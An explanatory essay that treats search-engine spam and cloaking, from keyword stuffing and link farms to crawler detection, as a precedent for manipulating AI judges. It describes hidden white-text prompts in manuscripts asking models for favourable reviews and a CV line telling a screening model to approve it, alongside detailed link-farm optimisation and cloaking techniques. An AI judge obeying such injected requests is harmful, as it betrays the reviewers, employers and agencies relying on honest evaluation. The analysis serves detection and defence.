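# Search-engine spam and cloaking as a precedent for the manipulation of AI judges

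## When the party being judged writes what the judge reads

Web spam is anything done to a page or its links to win a ranking that the page's real value does not justify. People have produced it for almost as long as search engines have existed. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, traces the older name "spamdexing" to 1996, when a writer used it for pages that site operators had filled with hundreds of extraneous terms. Large language models now help people review scientific papers and screen job applications. An AI judge is a language model whose score, ranking, review or summary feeds into a decision about the text it reads. The evaluated party is the person, firm or system that wrote the text and gains from a good verdict. Some evaluated parties have begun to write for the AI judge, much as website owners once wrote for the search engine.

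The website of Heaven's Gate, a cult in San Diego whose members killed themselves in 1997, had black text on a black background near the bottom of the page. Visitors couldn't see the text, but search engines picked up its many keywords from the page's code. Stanley, in *Keyword Spamming*, also found terms such as "ufo" and "millennium" repeated many times in the page's meta tags, code that describes a page to programs and that browsers do not display. Anyone who searched for those terms was likely to find the cult near the top of the results.

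In July 2025, The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) described a scientific manuscript with white text directly below its abstract. The text was a request for a favourable review, addressed to any language model a reviewer might be using. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such manuscripts among preprints, which are papers that authors post online before reviewers have approved them.

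### How a search engine ranks a page

Google's search engine works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler is a program that downloads pages, most of which it finds by following links from pages it already has. Google's crawler also runs each page's scripts in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites use scripts to load their text. During indexing, the engine analyses the text, titles and images, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group and stores the result in a large database. When someone types a query, the engine searches this database for matching pages and orders them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device.

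Older ranking methods were simpler, and they show what a page's author could reach. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 paper from Stanford University, describe a ranking score with two ingredients. Relevance measures how well the text of a page matches the query. Importance measures how popular the page is whatever the query, and engines often infer it from the number and standing of the pages that link to it. For relevance, engines used variants of a formula called TFIDF, which adds up a value for every term *t* that a page *p* shares with a query *q*:

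TFIDF(*p*, *q*) = Σ TF(*t*) · IDF(*t*)

Term frequency (TF) is the share of a page's words that match the term. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for terms that fewer documents contain. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, the word "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, so TF is 0.2, and 4 of the collection's 40 documents contain it, so IDF is 10. For the query "apple", the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. If its author types "apple" six more times, TF rises to 12/36 and the score to about 3.3, though readers learn nothing new. The author has complete control over TF but hardly any influence over IDF, which depends on everyone else's pages.

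### How an AI judge produces a score

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents an AI judge as a function, R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C). X is the text or texts under evaluation, and C is the context, meaning the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. P<sub>θ</sub> is the evaluation by a language model with parameters θ, and R is the result. With one text in X the result is usually a score, with two it is a preference, and with more it is a ranking. The parameters do not change during the evaluation. The operator tells the model what to assess entirely in words, in the same input that contains the text.

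For example, in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), researchers gave language models the Thai Bar Council's grading regulation, a bar exam question, the official answer and a student's answer. Each model had to return a tier from 1 to 8, a score from 0 to 10 that fitted the tier, and a paragraph of justification. Across the 150 student answers, only the question, the official answer and the student's answer changed in the prompt (the text that goes into the model).

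The template in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) is shorter, and its construction is easier to see. It has blanks for the original task, the response to evaluate and the scoring criteria. Software fills in the blanks and sends the result to the model as one continuous text. The model writes feedback and then an integer from 0 to 4, which other software can extract.

An AI judge receives the evaluated party's words in the same input as the operator's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the input that the model may treat as an instruction instead of as material to assess. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives inside a document rather than from the person using the model, as it usually does with an AI judge. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model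 to approve it for interview.

The cause lies in how language models work. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explained that a model has no internal category for "data" or "instructions" and "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers can mark off the document or train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The agency prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can persuade to use its authority on their behalf.

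Injected instructions do not always work. In Lin's tests, hidden requests for praise had no effect when the user had explicitly asked the model for a negative or critical review.

### Motive and access

Search users tend to look only at the first few results, so a high position brings visitors and therefore money. Castillo and Davison (2011), in *Adversarial Web Search*, cite an estimate that typical spammers in 2005 expected to earn around 6 US dollars for each sale of Viagra and 20 to 40 dollars for each new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to stay in profit. Anyone could publish a page and wait for the crawler. Spammers did not know the ranking method, and Castillo and Davison conclude that the spammers' best strategy was to manipulate every signal they believed the engine might use.

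An applicant for a public research grant is in a similar position to a search-engine spammer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes an applicant who wants a high score, knows that the agency uses a language model, and supplies the file that the model will process. The applicant has only one proposal, while the spammer had thousands of pages, but much more may depend on it. Bicakci wants agencies to keep the model and the scoring criteria confidential, because applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of doing better science. This secrecy helps less against prompt injection, because an applicant can ask for a high score in ordinary language without knowing how the model arrives at one.

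### Two definitions of web spam

Website owners and search engines never fully agreed on where legitimate improvement stops. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as deliberate action meant to give a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given its true value. They count any action intended to boost a page's ranking as spamming if it does not make the page more valuable, and they say that most professional search engine optimizers were spammers by this standard.

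In 2001 Alan Perkins, a search engine marketer, had proposed a test based on why somebody made a change, rather than on what the page is worth, as in Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition. Castillo and Davison quote him as defining spam as "any attempt to deceive a search engine's relevancy algorithm". Under his test, an action is not spam if people would still do it if search engines did not exist, or if a search engine has given written permission for it.

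The two differ on quite ordinary work. Suppose a firm changes the title of its home page from the company's name to a phrase that customers type into search engines. The change makes the page no more useful, so on a literal reading of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina the firm has spammed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004) raised this objection when a version of their paper was already in circulation. Perkins would not count the change as spam, because search engines openly encourage good titles.

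Suppose a site sends crawlers a copy of each article without the menus and advertisements. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call this a legitimate optimization that some engines might even welcome, since it helps them index the useful part. But under Perkins's test it is spam, because nobody would make such a copy if search engines did not exist, and an engine that tolerates the practice has not given written permission.

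ClickZ's *Ending the Cloaking Debate, Part 1*, a column for marketers, agreed with the spirit of Perkins's rule but found that it could be too restrictive. In its example, the owner of a long page about buying a used car splits it into three, on where to buy, how to negotiate and how to inspect the car, because a search engine ranks focused pages better. Human readers might have preferred the single page, but it is hard to see who has been deceived. Google gave website owners a softer version of the rule, advising them to ask, "Would I do this if search engines didn't exist?" Search Engine Roundtable's *A World Without the Search Engines* (2004) records the reply of Bill Slawski, an administrator of the Cre8asite Forums, that search engines do exist and the advice would not change that.

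Human assessors also disagree about what counts as spam. Castillo and Davison report two studies in which agreement between assessors, measured by kappa, was 0.45 and 0.56. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Both definitions carry over to AI judges with little change. The invisible request for a good review fails under both, since it adds nothing to the paper and its author would have had no reason to write it for human readers. The job applicant who rewrites a CV in the vocabulary of the advertisement because a model will screen it is a harder case. Many applicants did the same for human recruiters, so the practice passes Perkins's test. Under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition, the answer depends on whether the new wording gives the employer any useful information.

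### Boosting, hiding and the two views of a document

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also sort spam techniques by what they accomplish. Boosting techniques raise a page's score. Keyword stuffing, the piling up of search terms, raises its score for relevance, and a link farm, a group of pages built to link to it, raises its score for importance. Hiding techniques are meant to keep visitors and the search engine's own staff from noticing the boosting, and don't affect the score. They include hidden text and cloaking, in which a web server recognises a crawler by its network address, or by the name the crawler gives in its request, and sends it a different page from the one people get.

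Hiding works by making the machine view of a document (what the program receives) differ from the human view (what a person sees). ClickZ's *Ending the Cloaking Debate, Part 2* proposed to define cloaking by this difference alone, so any trick that makes a search engine record something other than what the searcher sees would count, including text in the colour of the background. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's narrower usage is more practical for anyone who has to find the spam, because an investigator can find hidden text by reading the source that everybody downloads, but has to compare what the server sends to different visitors to find a cloaked page.

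In papers and applications, too, a reviewer looks at a laid-out page, while the model may receive text that software has extracted from the file. According to Bicakci, a submitted file can also contain metadata, comments, hidden layers and its revision history, most of which a panel member would never open. Lin recommends that journals compare the extracted text with the text that character-recognition software reads from an image of the page, and likens this to methods for detecting cloaking on the web.

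Manipulation can also work when people and the model see the same text. Bicakci distinguishes invisible instructions from gaming, in which a proposal's visible wording exploits the model's known biases.

| Manipulation | Boosting technique | Hiding technique | Machine view and human view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven's Gate page, 1997 | Keyword stuffing | Hidden text, black on black | Differ: the program receives keywords where visitors see an empty area |
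| Link farm, early 2000s | Pages built to link to a target | None needed | Same: anyone can open the pages and follow the links |
| Manuscript, 2025 | Prompt injection that requests a good review | Hidden text, white on white | Differ: the model receives a request where reviewers see blank paper |
| Grant proposal tuned to a model, a threat that Bicakci describes | Wording chosen for the model's biases | None needed | Same: the panel reads the same sentences as the model |

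Prompt injection is a boosting technique, and the white lettering only conceals it. A request to the model in ordinary black type would still be prompt injection, though a reviewer would probably notice it. Comparing what a person sees with what the machine reads can expose the Heaven's Gate page and the manuscript, but not the link farm or the tuned proposal, because there the two views are the same.

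### Spam and quality are separate questions

Castillo and Davison describe spam and quality as "independent axes" and warn people who label spam not to assume that only bad pages use it. Spam and low quality tend to go together in practice, but all four combinations occur. BMW's German site was a good site that used spam, and Google temporarily removed it from its index in 2006. ClickZ's *Adversarial Information Retrieval* considers "totally relevant spam", a page that is bogus to the search engine but exactly what the user hoped to find. A hobbyist's page can be badly written and out of date yet contain no spam, because its owner has never thought about rankings.

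Likewise, a hidden request for praise in a manuscript is evidence about the author's conduct, but the research may be sound or worthless. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one judge prompt encloses the candidate text between markers and tells the model to check whether somebody crafted it to obtain a high score. If so, the model is to consider the text "of very poor quality", so the attempted manipulation lowers the grade. Bicakci would instead have the agency record suspicious content in a report alongside the evaluation, so that the panel can consider the proposal and the applicant's behaviour separately.

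## 1994 to 2005: keyword stuffing, hidden text and link farms

In the spring of 1994 the World Wide Web Worm, one of the first search engines, had an index of 110,000 pages and documents and answered about 1,500 queries a day. By November 1997 another engine, AltaVista, claimed to handle roughly 20 million a day. The web was also becoming more commercial, and the share of web servers on .com addresses grew from 1.5% in 1993 to over 60% in 1997. These figures come from *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper in which Brin and Page presented Google as a university prototype. The paper also says that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Most engines ranked a page largely by the words on it, which the page's author controlled.

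### Repetition, dumping and weaving

In the TFIDF example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, where "apple" has an IDF of 10, a 30-word page that uses the word 6 times scores 2. If its author adds "apple" thirty more times, the word makes up 36 of the page's 60 words, so TF is 0.6 and the score rises to 6. A careful 600-word article about apples that uses the word 18 times has a TF of 0.03 and scores 0.3, a twentieth of the stuffed page's score. Further repetition raises the score by less and less, because TF cannot exceed 1 and the score cannot exceed 10, but the spammer only has to outscore competing pages.

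Commercial engines used more elaborate versions of the formula, such as ones that gave extra weight to words in the title. They had the same weakness, which affected results even when nobody was trying to manipulate them. Brin and Page saw a major engine answer the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained a picture and a three-word insult, two words of which matched the query.

Repetition helps a page with a few chosen queries. Spammers who wanted visitors from as many queries as possible used dumping instead, which means adding a large number of unrelated words to a page, sometimes a whole dictionary. If only two or three pages on the web contain an obscure word, a spam page that contains it will appear near the top of the results for that word, even though the word makes up a tiny share of the page's text and gives it a low score.

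Search engines soon began filtering out pages that repeated a keyword too often, according to *Spam*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook on information retrieval. Some spammers got around these filters by weaving, which meant copying a real text, such as a news article, and inserting search terms at random to dilute the repetition. The copy could also rank for the article's own subject if that subject was rare enough. Other spammers quickly produced pages by joining sentences from several sources, a technique that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call phrase stitching. These pages might appear in results for any of the original topics.

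### Hidden text and the keywords tag

A page that repeats "maui golf real estate" fifty times will annoy anyone who wants to buy a house on Maui, so spammers hid the repeated words by making them the same colour as the background. The designer of the Heaven's Gate page did this too.

An engine could catch the simplest hidden text by comparing its colour with that of the page. But spammers could also set colours in a separate style sheet, or use a script to make part of a page invisible after it loaded. Crawlers of the period generally did not run scripts, so the engine could not reliably determine what a visitor would see. Spammers also hid links by attaching them to transparent images one pixel wide.

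Spammers didn't need to hide words in the keywords meta tag, where an author could list a page's subjects, because browsers never displayed it. They could list anything there without putting off readers. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that attempts to use such metadata in web search had largely failed, because any text "not directly represented to the user is abused to manipulate search engines". Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that by 2005 search engines gave meta tags low priority or ignored them completely because of heavy spamming.

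Spammers also stuffed page titles, yet engines kept giving extra weight to words in the title, probably partly because people see the title, so filling it with junk does the author some harm. Stuffing the keywords tag, which people don't normally see, had no such drawback, and an engine could ignore the tag and still use the page itself. This hurt honest authors, because engines then ignored their accurate descriptions too.

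### Links, which the author did not control

Spam was one reason search engines needed a new ranking method. Another was that the number of indexed pages had grown by orders of magnitude, while people still looked at only the first few tens of results. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines appeared in its own top ten results for its name. Matching words did not help an engine choose among thousands of pages that all contained them. *Challenges in Running a Commercial Web Search Engine*, a 2004 set of slides by the Google engineer Singhal, gives the example of a BBC article and a slightly modified copy on an unknown website, which a method that compares text would rate equally.

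Brin and Page borrowed a solution from academic citations. They distinguished a document's contents from external information about it, such as the reputation of its source or the number of citations to it. On the web, links could serve as citations. The important difference from words, for spam, was that links came from people other than the page's author. An author can type "apple" another thirty times but can't make the BBC link to the page. An AI judge that reads only a submitted manuscript is in the same position as the older engines, because the party being evaluated wrote all the evidence.

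PageRank, the score that Brin and Page devised, does not simply count links. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page has many other links. For a page *A* with links from pages *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, the score is

PR(*A*) = (1 − *c*)/*N* + *c* · [PR(*T*₁)/*L*(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/*L*(*T*ₙ)]

Here *N* is the number of pages on the web, *L*(*T*) is the number of links that leave page *T*, and *c* is the damping factor, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. They left out the division by *N*, which makes every score *N* times larger but does not change the order of the pages. Each score depends on others, so a computer can start with equal scores and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change. For 26 million pages, this took a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

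Brin and Page explained the formula with a "random surfer", an imaginary person who clicks on link after link but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. When *c* is 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. Because the jump can land anywhere, every page receives a score of (1 − *c*)/*N* even if nobody links to it.

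Google also credited a page with the words that other people used in their links to it, known as anchor text. These words often described a page better than the page itself did, and they let the engine find images and programs that had no text. However, they also let outsiders influence what a page ranked for. During the 2004 presidential election, several engines ranked George W. Bush's home page first for "miserable failure". Castillo and Davison attribute this to a coordinated effort by bloggers and other web authors around the world, who had linked the phrase to the page.

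Some link-based scores still relied on evidence that a page's author controlled. HITS, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in 1999, gives each page an authority score for the links it receives and a hub score for the links it sends to good authorities. Authors choose their own outgoing links, so they could easily inflate a hub score by linking to well-known sites. Some copied whole web directories, such as Yahoo's, gaining thousands of reputable outgoing links at once.

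### How a link farm works

PageRank was vulnerable because it gave every page a small score just for existing. An author who could not control other people's pages could still make more of their own. A link farm collects the scores of many such pages and passes them to one target. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina observe that link farms were once prohibitively expensive but became very common as the prices of domain names and web hosting fell.

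The same two researchers worked out what a farm could achieve. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, considered a target page and *k* farm pages under one owner. Each farm page has a single link, which goes to the target, and the target links back to all *k* farm pages. Assume for now that nobody outside the farm links to it. Write *t* for the target's score and *f* for the score of each farm page. The target divides its score among *k* links, so

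*f* = (1 − *c*)/*N* + *c* · *t*/*k*

The target receives the whole of what each farm page passes on, so

*t* = (1 − *c*)/*N* + *c* · *k* · *f*

Putting the expression for *f* into the second equation gives

*t* = (1 − *c*)/*N* + *ck*(1 − *c*)/*N* + *c*²*t*

and, after moving the last term to the left and dividing,

*t* = (1 − *c*)(*ck* + 1) / ((1 − *c*²)*N*)

With *c* = 0.85 and *k* = 1,000, this comes to about 460/*N*. If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/*N*. The target therefore has about 460 times the average score, even though only its owner has linked to it.

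The farm has not created any score overall. Each farm page ends up with about 0.54/*N*, and the 1,001 pages together have 1,001/*N*, the same as 1,001 average pages. The links move nearly half of this total to the one page that the spammer wants people to find. If the target did not link back to the farm pages, it would be a dead end with a score of about 128/*N*, because score that reached it would leave the calculation instead of returning through those pages.

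Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no arrangement of the same pages does better. Farm pages should link to the target and nothing else, and the target should link only to farm pages. Any links that the spammer manages to obtain from outside should go straight to the target. If outside pages pass a total of λ to the target, the formula becomes

*t* = [*c*λ + (1 − *c*)(*ck* + 1)/*N*] / (1 − *c*²)

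One outside link can raise the target's score as much as many farm pages. If a page has 100 times the average score and ten links, one of them to the target, it passes 10/*N* to the target. By the formula, this raises the target's score as much as 67 additional farm pages would.

Spammers could also gain by cooperating. If two spammers with farms of 1,000 pages each link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links to the farm pages, each target's score rises from 460/*N* to 851/*N*. The combined score of all the pages stays the same, but less of it goes to the farm pages, where it doesn't help the spammers. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina acknowledged that they might seem to be instructing spammers, but said that spammers already used all of these techniques widely.

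### Eleven of the top twenty

In *Ranking the Web Frontier*, Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004), of IBM's Almaden laboratory, computed PageRank for the first 100 million pages of a crawl of more than a billion. Of the 20 pages with the highest scores, 11 were pornographic, and all 11 appeared to have got there through link farms. Spammers had created a great many pages that linked to a single one, sometimes through intermediate layers that concentrated the score step by step. They needed to do little else besides getting as many pages crawled as possible.

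The experiment shows what happened to PageRank when it had no defense against spam. Its top 20 pages were not the results of any search. A commercial engine would have combined PageRank with the words of a query and removed some of the spam by other means.

The incomplete crawl made the problem worse. The crawler had found links to far more pages than it had fetched, and the calculation treated the unfetched ones as dead ends and divided the score that reached them equally among all pages. Link farms depend on such equal shares, which had a weight of 0.82 in this calculation rather than the 0.15 that the formula alone would suggest.

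Eiron and colleagues then ranked whole websites instead of pages, so that a thousand pages on one site would count no more than one page. This ranking was less distorted, but they still judged 14 of the top 100 sites questionable, including two pornographic sites and six that offered to exchange links. Spammers had found a weakness in this method too. The owner of a domain name can put any number of site names in front of it at almost no cost. The crawl had found 1,442,013 such names under a single .com domain that belonged to a pornography company, and the researchers could think of no reason for them except to manipulate a ranking of this kind.

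Restricting the random surfer's jumps to two trusted sites, microsoft.com and yahoo.com, worked much better and left no pornography among the top 1,000 pages.

### Spreading trust from a few checked sites

Brin and Page had foreseen this in 1998. They wrote that restricting the random jump to a single page or a group of pages could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". The farm equations show why. If the surfer never jumps to a farm page, the term (1 − *c*)/*N* disappears from both of them and the target's score falls to

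*t* = *c*λ/(1 − *c*²)

The number of farm pages, *k*, no longer appears. A farm with no links from outside scores zero, however large it is. A farm with such links can still multiply the score it receives through them, by about three when *c* is 0.85, but the spammer must first get that score from someone else's pages.

Two sites chosen by hand are a poor guide to the whole web, because a page's score then depends on how close it is to Microsoft or Yahoo. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed TrustRank, which uses a larger and more carefully chosen set of starting points. An expert inspects a small number of candidate sites and keeps the reputable ones as seeds, which share all the trust at the start. The computer then runs PageRank with jumps only to the seeds, so that trust flows outward from them along links and gets weaker at every step.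 The method relies on the observation that reputable sites seldom link to spam.

Gyöngyi and colleagues rigorously selected 178 seed sites from the AltaVista search engine's index, which covered about 31 million sites. They ran the calculation for 20 rounds with a damping factor of 0.85. They concluded that they could filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web, according to the summary in Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. Human judgments on fewer than 200 sites could thus affect the ranking of millions, which made it practical to have people judge the seeds, the one task that spammers found hard to corrupt.

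TrustRank left some spam in place. *Topical TrustRank*, a later paper, describes a version that divides the seeds by topic and calculates trust separately for each topic. In tests on two large collections, the best variant reduced spam among top-ranked sites by as much as 43.1% compared with the original. Whatever the seeds, an honest new site that nobody has linked to still gets no trust, just like an isolated link farm.

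### Getting links from honest pages

Once a page's score depended on links from reputable pages, spammers looked for ways to get them. Some built what Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, with hidden links to a spam page. People who linked to these pages unknowingly raised the spam page's score. Other spammers got links past the editors of web directories, which tended to have high-scoring pages.

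Spammers also bought domain names whose owners had failed to renew them. Links to the old site remained across the web, with anchor text describing its former contents, so the buyer inherited the site's recommendations. Singhal gives the example of a domain whose incoming links read "The War on Freedom: How and Why America was attacked". The people who made such links had recommended the old site sincerely, so testing their sincerity would not have helped the search engine.

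Spammers could get links most easily from the growing number of pages on which anyone could write. Guestbooks and message boards had long allowed this, and now blogs had comment sections. A simple program could visit blogs at random and leave comments with links. Gilad Mishne, David Carmel and Ronny Lempel explain in a paper in Davison's *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2005) that blogs were attractive targets because they changed often and linked to one another heavily, which gave many of them fairly high scores. The links were meant for search engines' crawlers, and spammers did not expect readers to click on them.

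Blog owners tried making commenters register or solve a puzzle that programs find difficult, closing comments on old posts, forbidding links, and blocking the network addresses of known spammers. Mishne and colleagues found a drawback in each defence. Registration discouraged the spontaneous replies that many bloggers valued, and a ban on links also removed legitimate links, which search engines needed. Spammers got around address blocks by sending their comments through other computers. None of these measures dealt with the spam already on millions of pages.

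Mishne and colleagues proposed to compare the vocabulary of the blog post with that of the comment and of the page it linked to. A casino advertisement under a post about gardening uses different words from the post. They measured the difference between two texts with a standard quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(Θ₁‖Θ₂) = Σ *p*(*w*|Θ₁) · log [*p*(*w*|Θ₁)/*p*(*w*|Θ₂)]

The sum runs over all words *w*, and *p*(*w*|Θ₁) and *p*(*w*|Θ₂) are the estimated probabilities of the word in each text. The result is 0 when both texts use every word equally often, and grows as their word frequencies diverge. The program then sorts a post's comments into a group close to the post and a group further away, and treats the second group as spam. The method needs no training examples. A spammer could defeat part of the test by borrowing words from the post, but would also have to disguise the linked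 page.

### The nofollow tag

In 2005 Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed with makers of blogging software to introduce "nofollow", a value that a website could add to a link's code to show that it did not vouch for the link. Search engines would then ignore the link when scoring the page it pointed to. Blogging software could automatically add the value to every link in the comments. Readers could still click on these links, but spammers who left them would gain nothing in the rankings.

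Nofollow targeted the motive for comment spam by removing the reward from all comment links, including legitimate ones. It did not identify spam or stop anybody from posting it. Bloggers disagreed about whether this was worth it. A thoughtful commenter's link to a relevant article no longer gave that article any credit, and critics worried about the effect on a community that depended on links. They also feared that site owners would abuse the tag. Many bloggers did not intend to use it. When Mishne and colleagues wrote their paper, Yahoo's search blog, which had announced nofollow, had not adopted it.

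There does not seem to be a published count of comment spam from before and after the change, so it is not known whether it fell, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect was large. The nofollow tag removed the reward only on sites that used it. A program that posts comments costs almost nothing to run, so spammers had little reason to find out which blogs used the tag and avoid them. A few visitors might click on the links anyway. Castillo and Davison's survey still treated publicly writable pages separately six years later. The number of spam comments hardly mattered to the search engines as long as the links in them no longer counted.

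### Finding spam by its statistics

People could inspect a few hundred sites but not a few billion pages, so researchers looked for measurable traces of spam. It helped that programs wrote most spam pages, and wrote them for other programs. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) reported such traces, and *Survey on Web Spam Detection* (Spirin and Han) summarises the main ones. Spam pages had unusually long addresses with an unusual number of dots, dashes and digits. Of the 100 longest host names the researchers found, 80 belonged to adult sites and 11 to sites about credit. Spam pages on the same host tended to have nearly the same number of words, and their content changed very quickly from week to week, in some cases on every request.

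Farms also had recognizable link patterns. Members of a farm often link to the same sites that link to them, which is less common among unrelated sites. Researchers used this overlap to identify an initial group of suspect pages, then added other pages closely linked to the group. An engine could give less weight to the links between these pages without removing any of the pages from its index.

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues looked for features of a page's text that separated spam from other pages. They labelled by hand 17,168 English pages, chosen at random from a crawl MSN Search made in August 2004. Most pages in the sample with 24 or more words in the title were spam. So was every page whose words averaged ten letters, because spammers had run search terms together into words like "freepictures" to catch people who forget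 the space.

Their best single test used an ordinary compression program, which replaces repeated passages with short references to the first occurrence. A page that repeats itself therefore shrinks more than normal prose. The typical page shrank to about half its size. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter or less, 70% were spam. Few pages were that repetitive, though, and the test alone found only 27.9% of the spam.

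Other tests covered the opposite case, pages full of random words. One measured the share of very common words such as "the" and "of", which is large in normal English but not in text drawn evenly from a dictionary. A spammer could defeat this test by repeating one common word, so Ntoulas and colleagues also counted how many different common words a page used. They also checked whether groups of three or four consecutive words were plausible English.

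No single measure was good enough, so they trained a program to combine them in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on a page's features. The best version, which took a weighted vote among ten such trees, found 86.2% of the spam, and 91.1% of the pages it labelled as spam were spam. It wrongly labelled 199 of the 14,804 honest pages, or 1.3%. That rate is low for a classifier, but if the sample was typical, the program would have flagged roughly 660,000 honest English pages in the full crawl of 105 million.

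Ranking methods were also moving from a single formula to a combination of many features. *Beyond PageRank*, a paper on machine learning for ranking, argues that a score built from many features is harder to manipulate, particularly if outsiders do not know which ones it uses. With PageRank alone, spammers only had to get more pages to link to theirs.

### How much of the web was spam

Several groups tried to measure search-engine spam in these years by having people look at a sample of pages or sites, but they drew their samples differently.

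| Crawl | Sample that people checked | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2002, 429 million pages reached from Yahoo's home page (Fetterly and colleagues) | 535 pages chosen at random | 6.9% of pages |
| November 2002 to February 2003, 150 million pages visited weekly (Fetterly and colleagues) | 751 pages | 8.1% of pages |
| August 2003, AltaVista's index of 31 million sites (Gyöngyi and colleagues) | 748 sites, drawn from 20 bands of PageRank | 18% of sites |
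| August 2004, English pages from MSN Search's crawl of 105 million (Ntoulas and colleagues) | 17,168 pages chosen at random | 13.8% of pages |

The table doesn't establish a rising trend, because the AltaVista figure counts sites rather than pages and the sample heavily favoured important sites. The researchers divided all the sites into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the total PageRank, and picked 50 sites from each band, although the top band had only 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. The 18% is therefore not an estimate for the whole web, but the sample does show where the spam was. Almost a fifth of the sites sampled from the second-highest band were spam, as were nearly half of those from the ninth and tenth bands. Link spammers had obtained PageRank scores meant for pages that other people valued.

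Ntoulas and colleagues also drew separate random samples from the eight largest top-level domains (the endings of web addresses), which together held 80% of the pages in the crawl. About 70% of the pages in .biz were spam, compared with 35% in .us and 20% in .com. They found none in their sample from .edu, which American universities use. Among languages, French had the highest share of spam at about 25%, followed by German at 22%. All these figures are probably too low for the web of 2004, because the crawler was biased towards well-connected pages and already discarded some spam.

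A spam page in an index uses the search engine's storage and computing time, but it harms users only when it appears in their results. Castillo and Davison point out that random samples probably understate how much spam users saw, since spammers aimed for the top results first. Singhal estimated that spammers could make about 4.5 billion dollars a year, assuming 500 million searches a day on all engines, of which 5% had commercial value at 50 cents a click. This is a ceiling, as it assumes that spammers get a click from every one of those commercial searches. Singhal warns in his slides that spammers can and will attack any technique. He adds that Google was winning according to its internal measurements, but gives no figures.

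## 2002 to 2016: cloaking and the attempts to detect it

Ntoulas and colleagues' spam tests examined the page a crawler had downloaded, so spammers could evade them by cloaking, which means showing the crawler a different page from the one people see. A spammer could send the crawler an article copied from CNN or Wikipedia, which would pass any test for repetition or odd vocabulary, and send people an advertisement for pills. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, trace the word "cloaking" to 1999 at the latest. They quote the search journalist Danny Sullivan, who wrote in September 2000 that every major optimization firm he knew of that charged by results used the technique.

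In 2002, Henzinger, Motwani and Silverstein suggested that a search engine could detect cloaking by crawling the same page twice. They admitted that two copies of a news page might differ only because the headlines had changed. Much of the later research dealt with this difficulty.

### How a server tells a crawler from a person

To fetch a web page, a program sends the server a request that includes a line called the User-Agent, which identifies the program. A browser gives its name and version, and Google's crawler gives the name "Googlebot". The simplest cloaking software looks for crawlers' names in this line. Anyone can write anything there, so more careful cloakers check the network address that the request came from. They compare it with a list of addresses that search engines use, or look up which organisation it belongs to in the internet's naming system.

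Cloaking software can also distinguish people from crawlers by their behaviour. People usually reach a spam page by clicking on a search result, and their browsers then report the previous page's address in a line called the Referer. Browsers also run scripts, which many crawlers of the 2000s did not. Because crawlers routinely revisit pages, some cloaking software shows its real content to each IP address only once a day.

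A search engine can send a disguised crawler from a new address, but Wang and colleagues point out that the disguise may not last. If a page shows its spam to one unfamiliar address and then disappears from the search results, the spammer can guess that the address belonged to the search engine. Journals and employers do not have this problem with a submitted manuscript or CV, because the file is the same whoever opens it. The problem returns when an AI agent fetches pages from a server that the evaluated party controls.

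Most differences between the pages two visitors receive are innocent. Sites send phones a narrower layout and French visitors a French page, greet returning customers by name, and rotate advertisements. Many sites also try to keep out all automated visitors, for reasons unrelated to search rankings. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a scan of the 100,000 most popular sites in which 14% of front pages detected OpenWPM, a crawler that researchers use. The figure rose to 19% when the crawler also visited inner pages.

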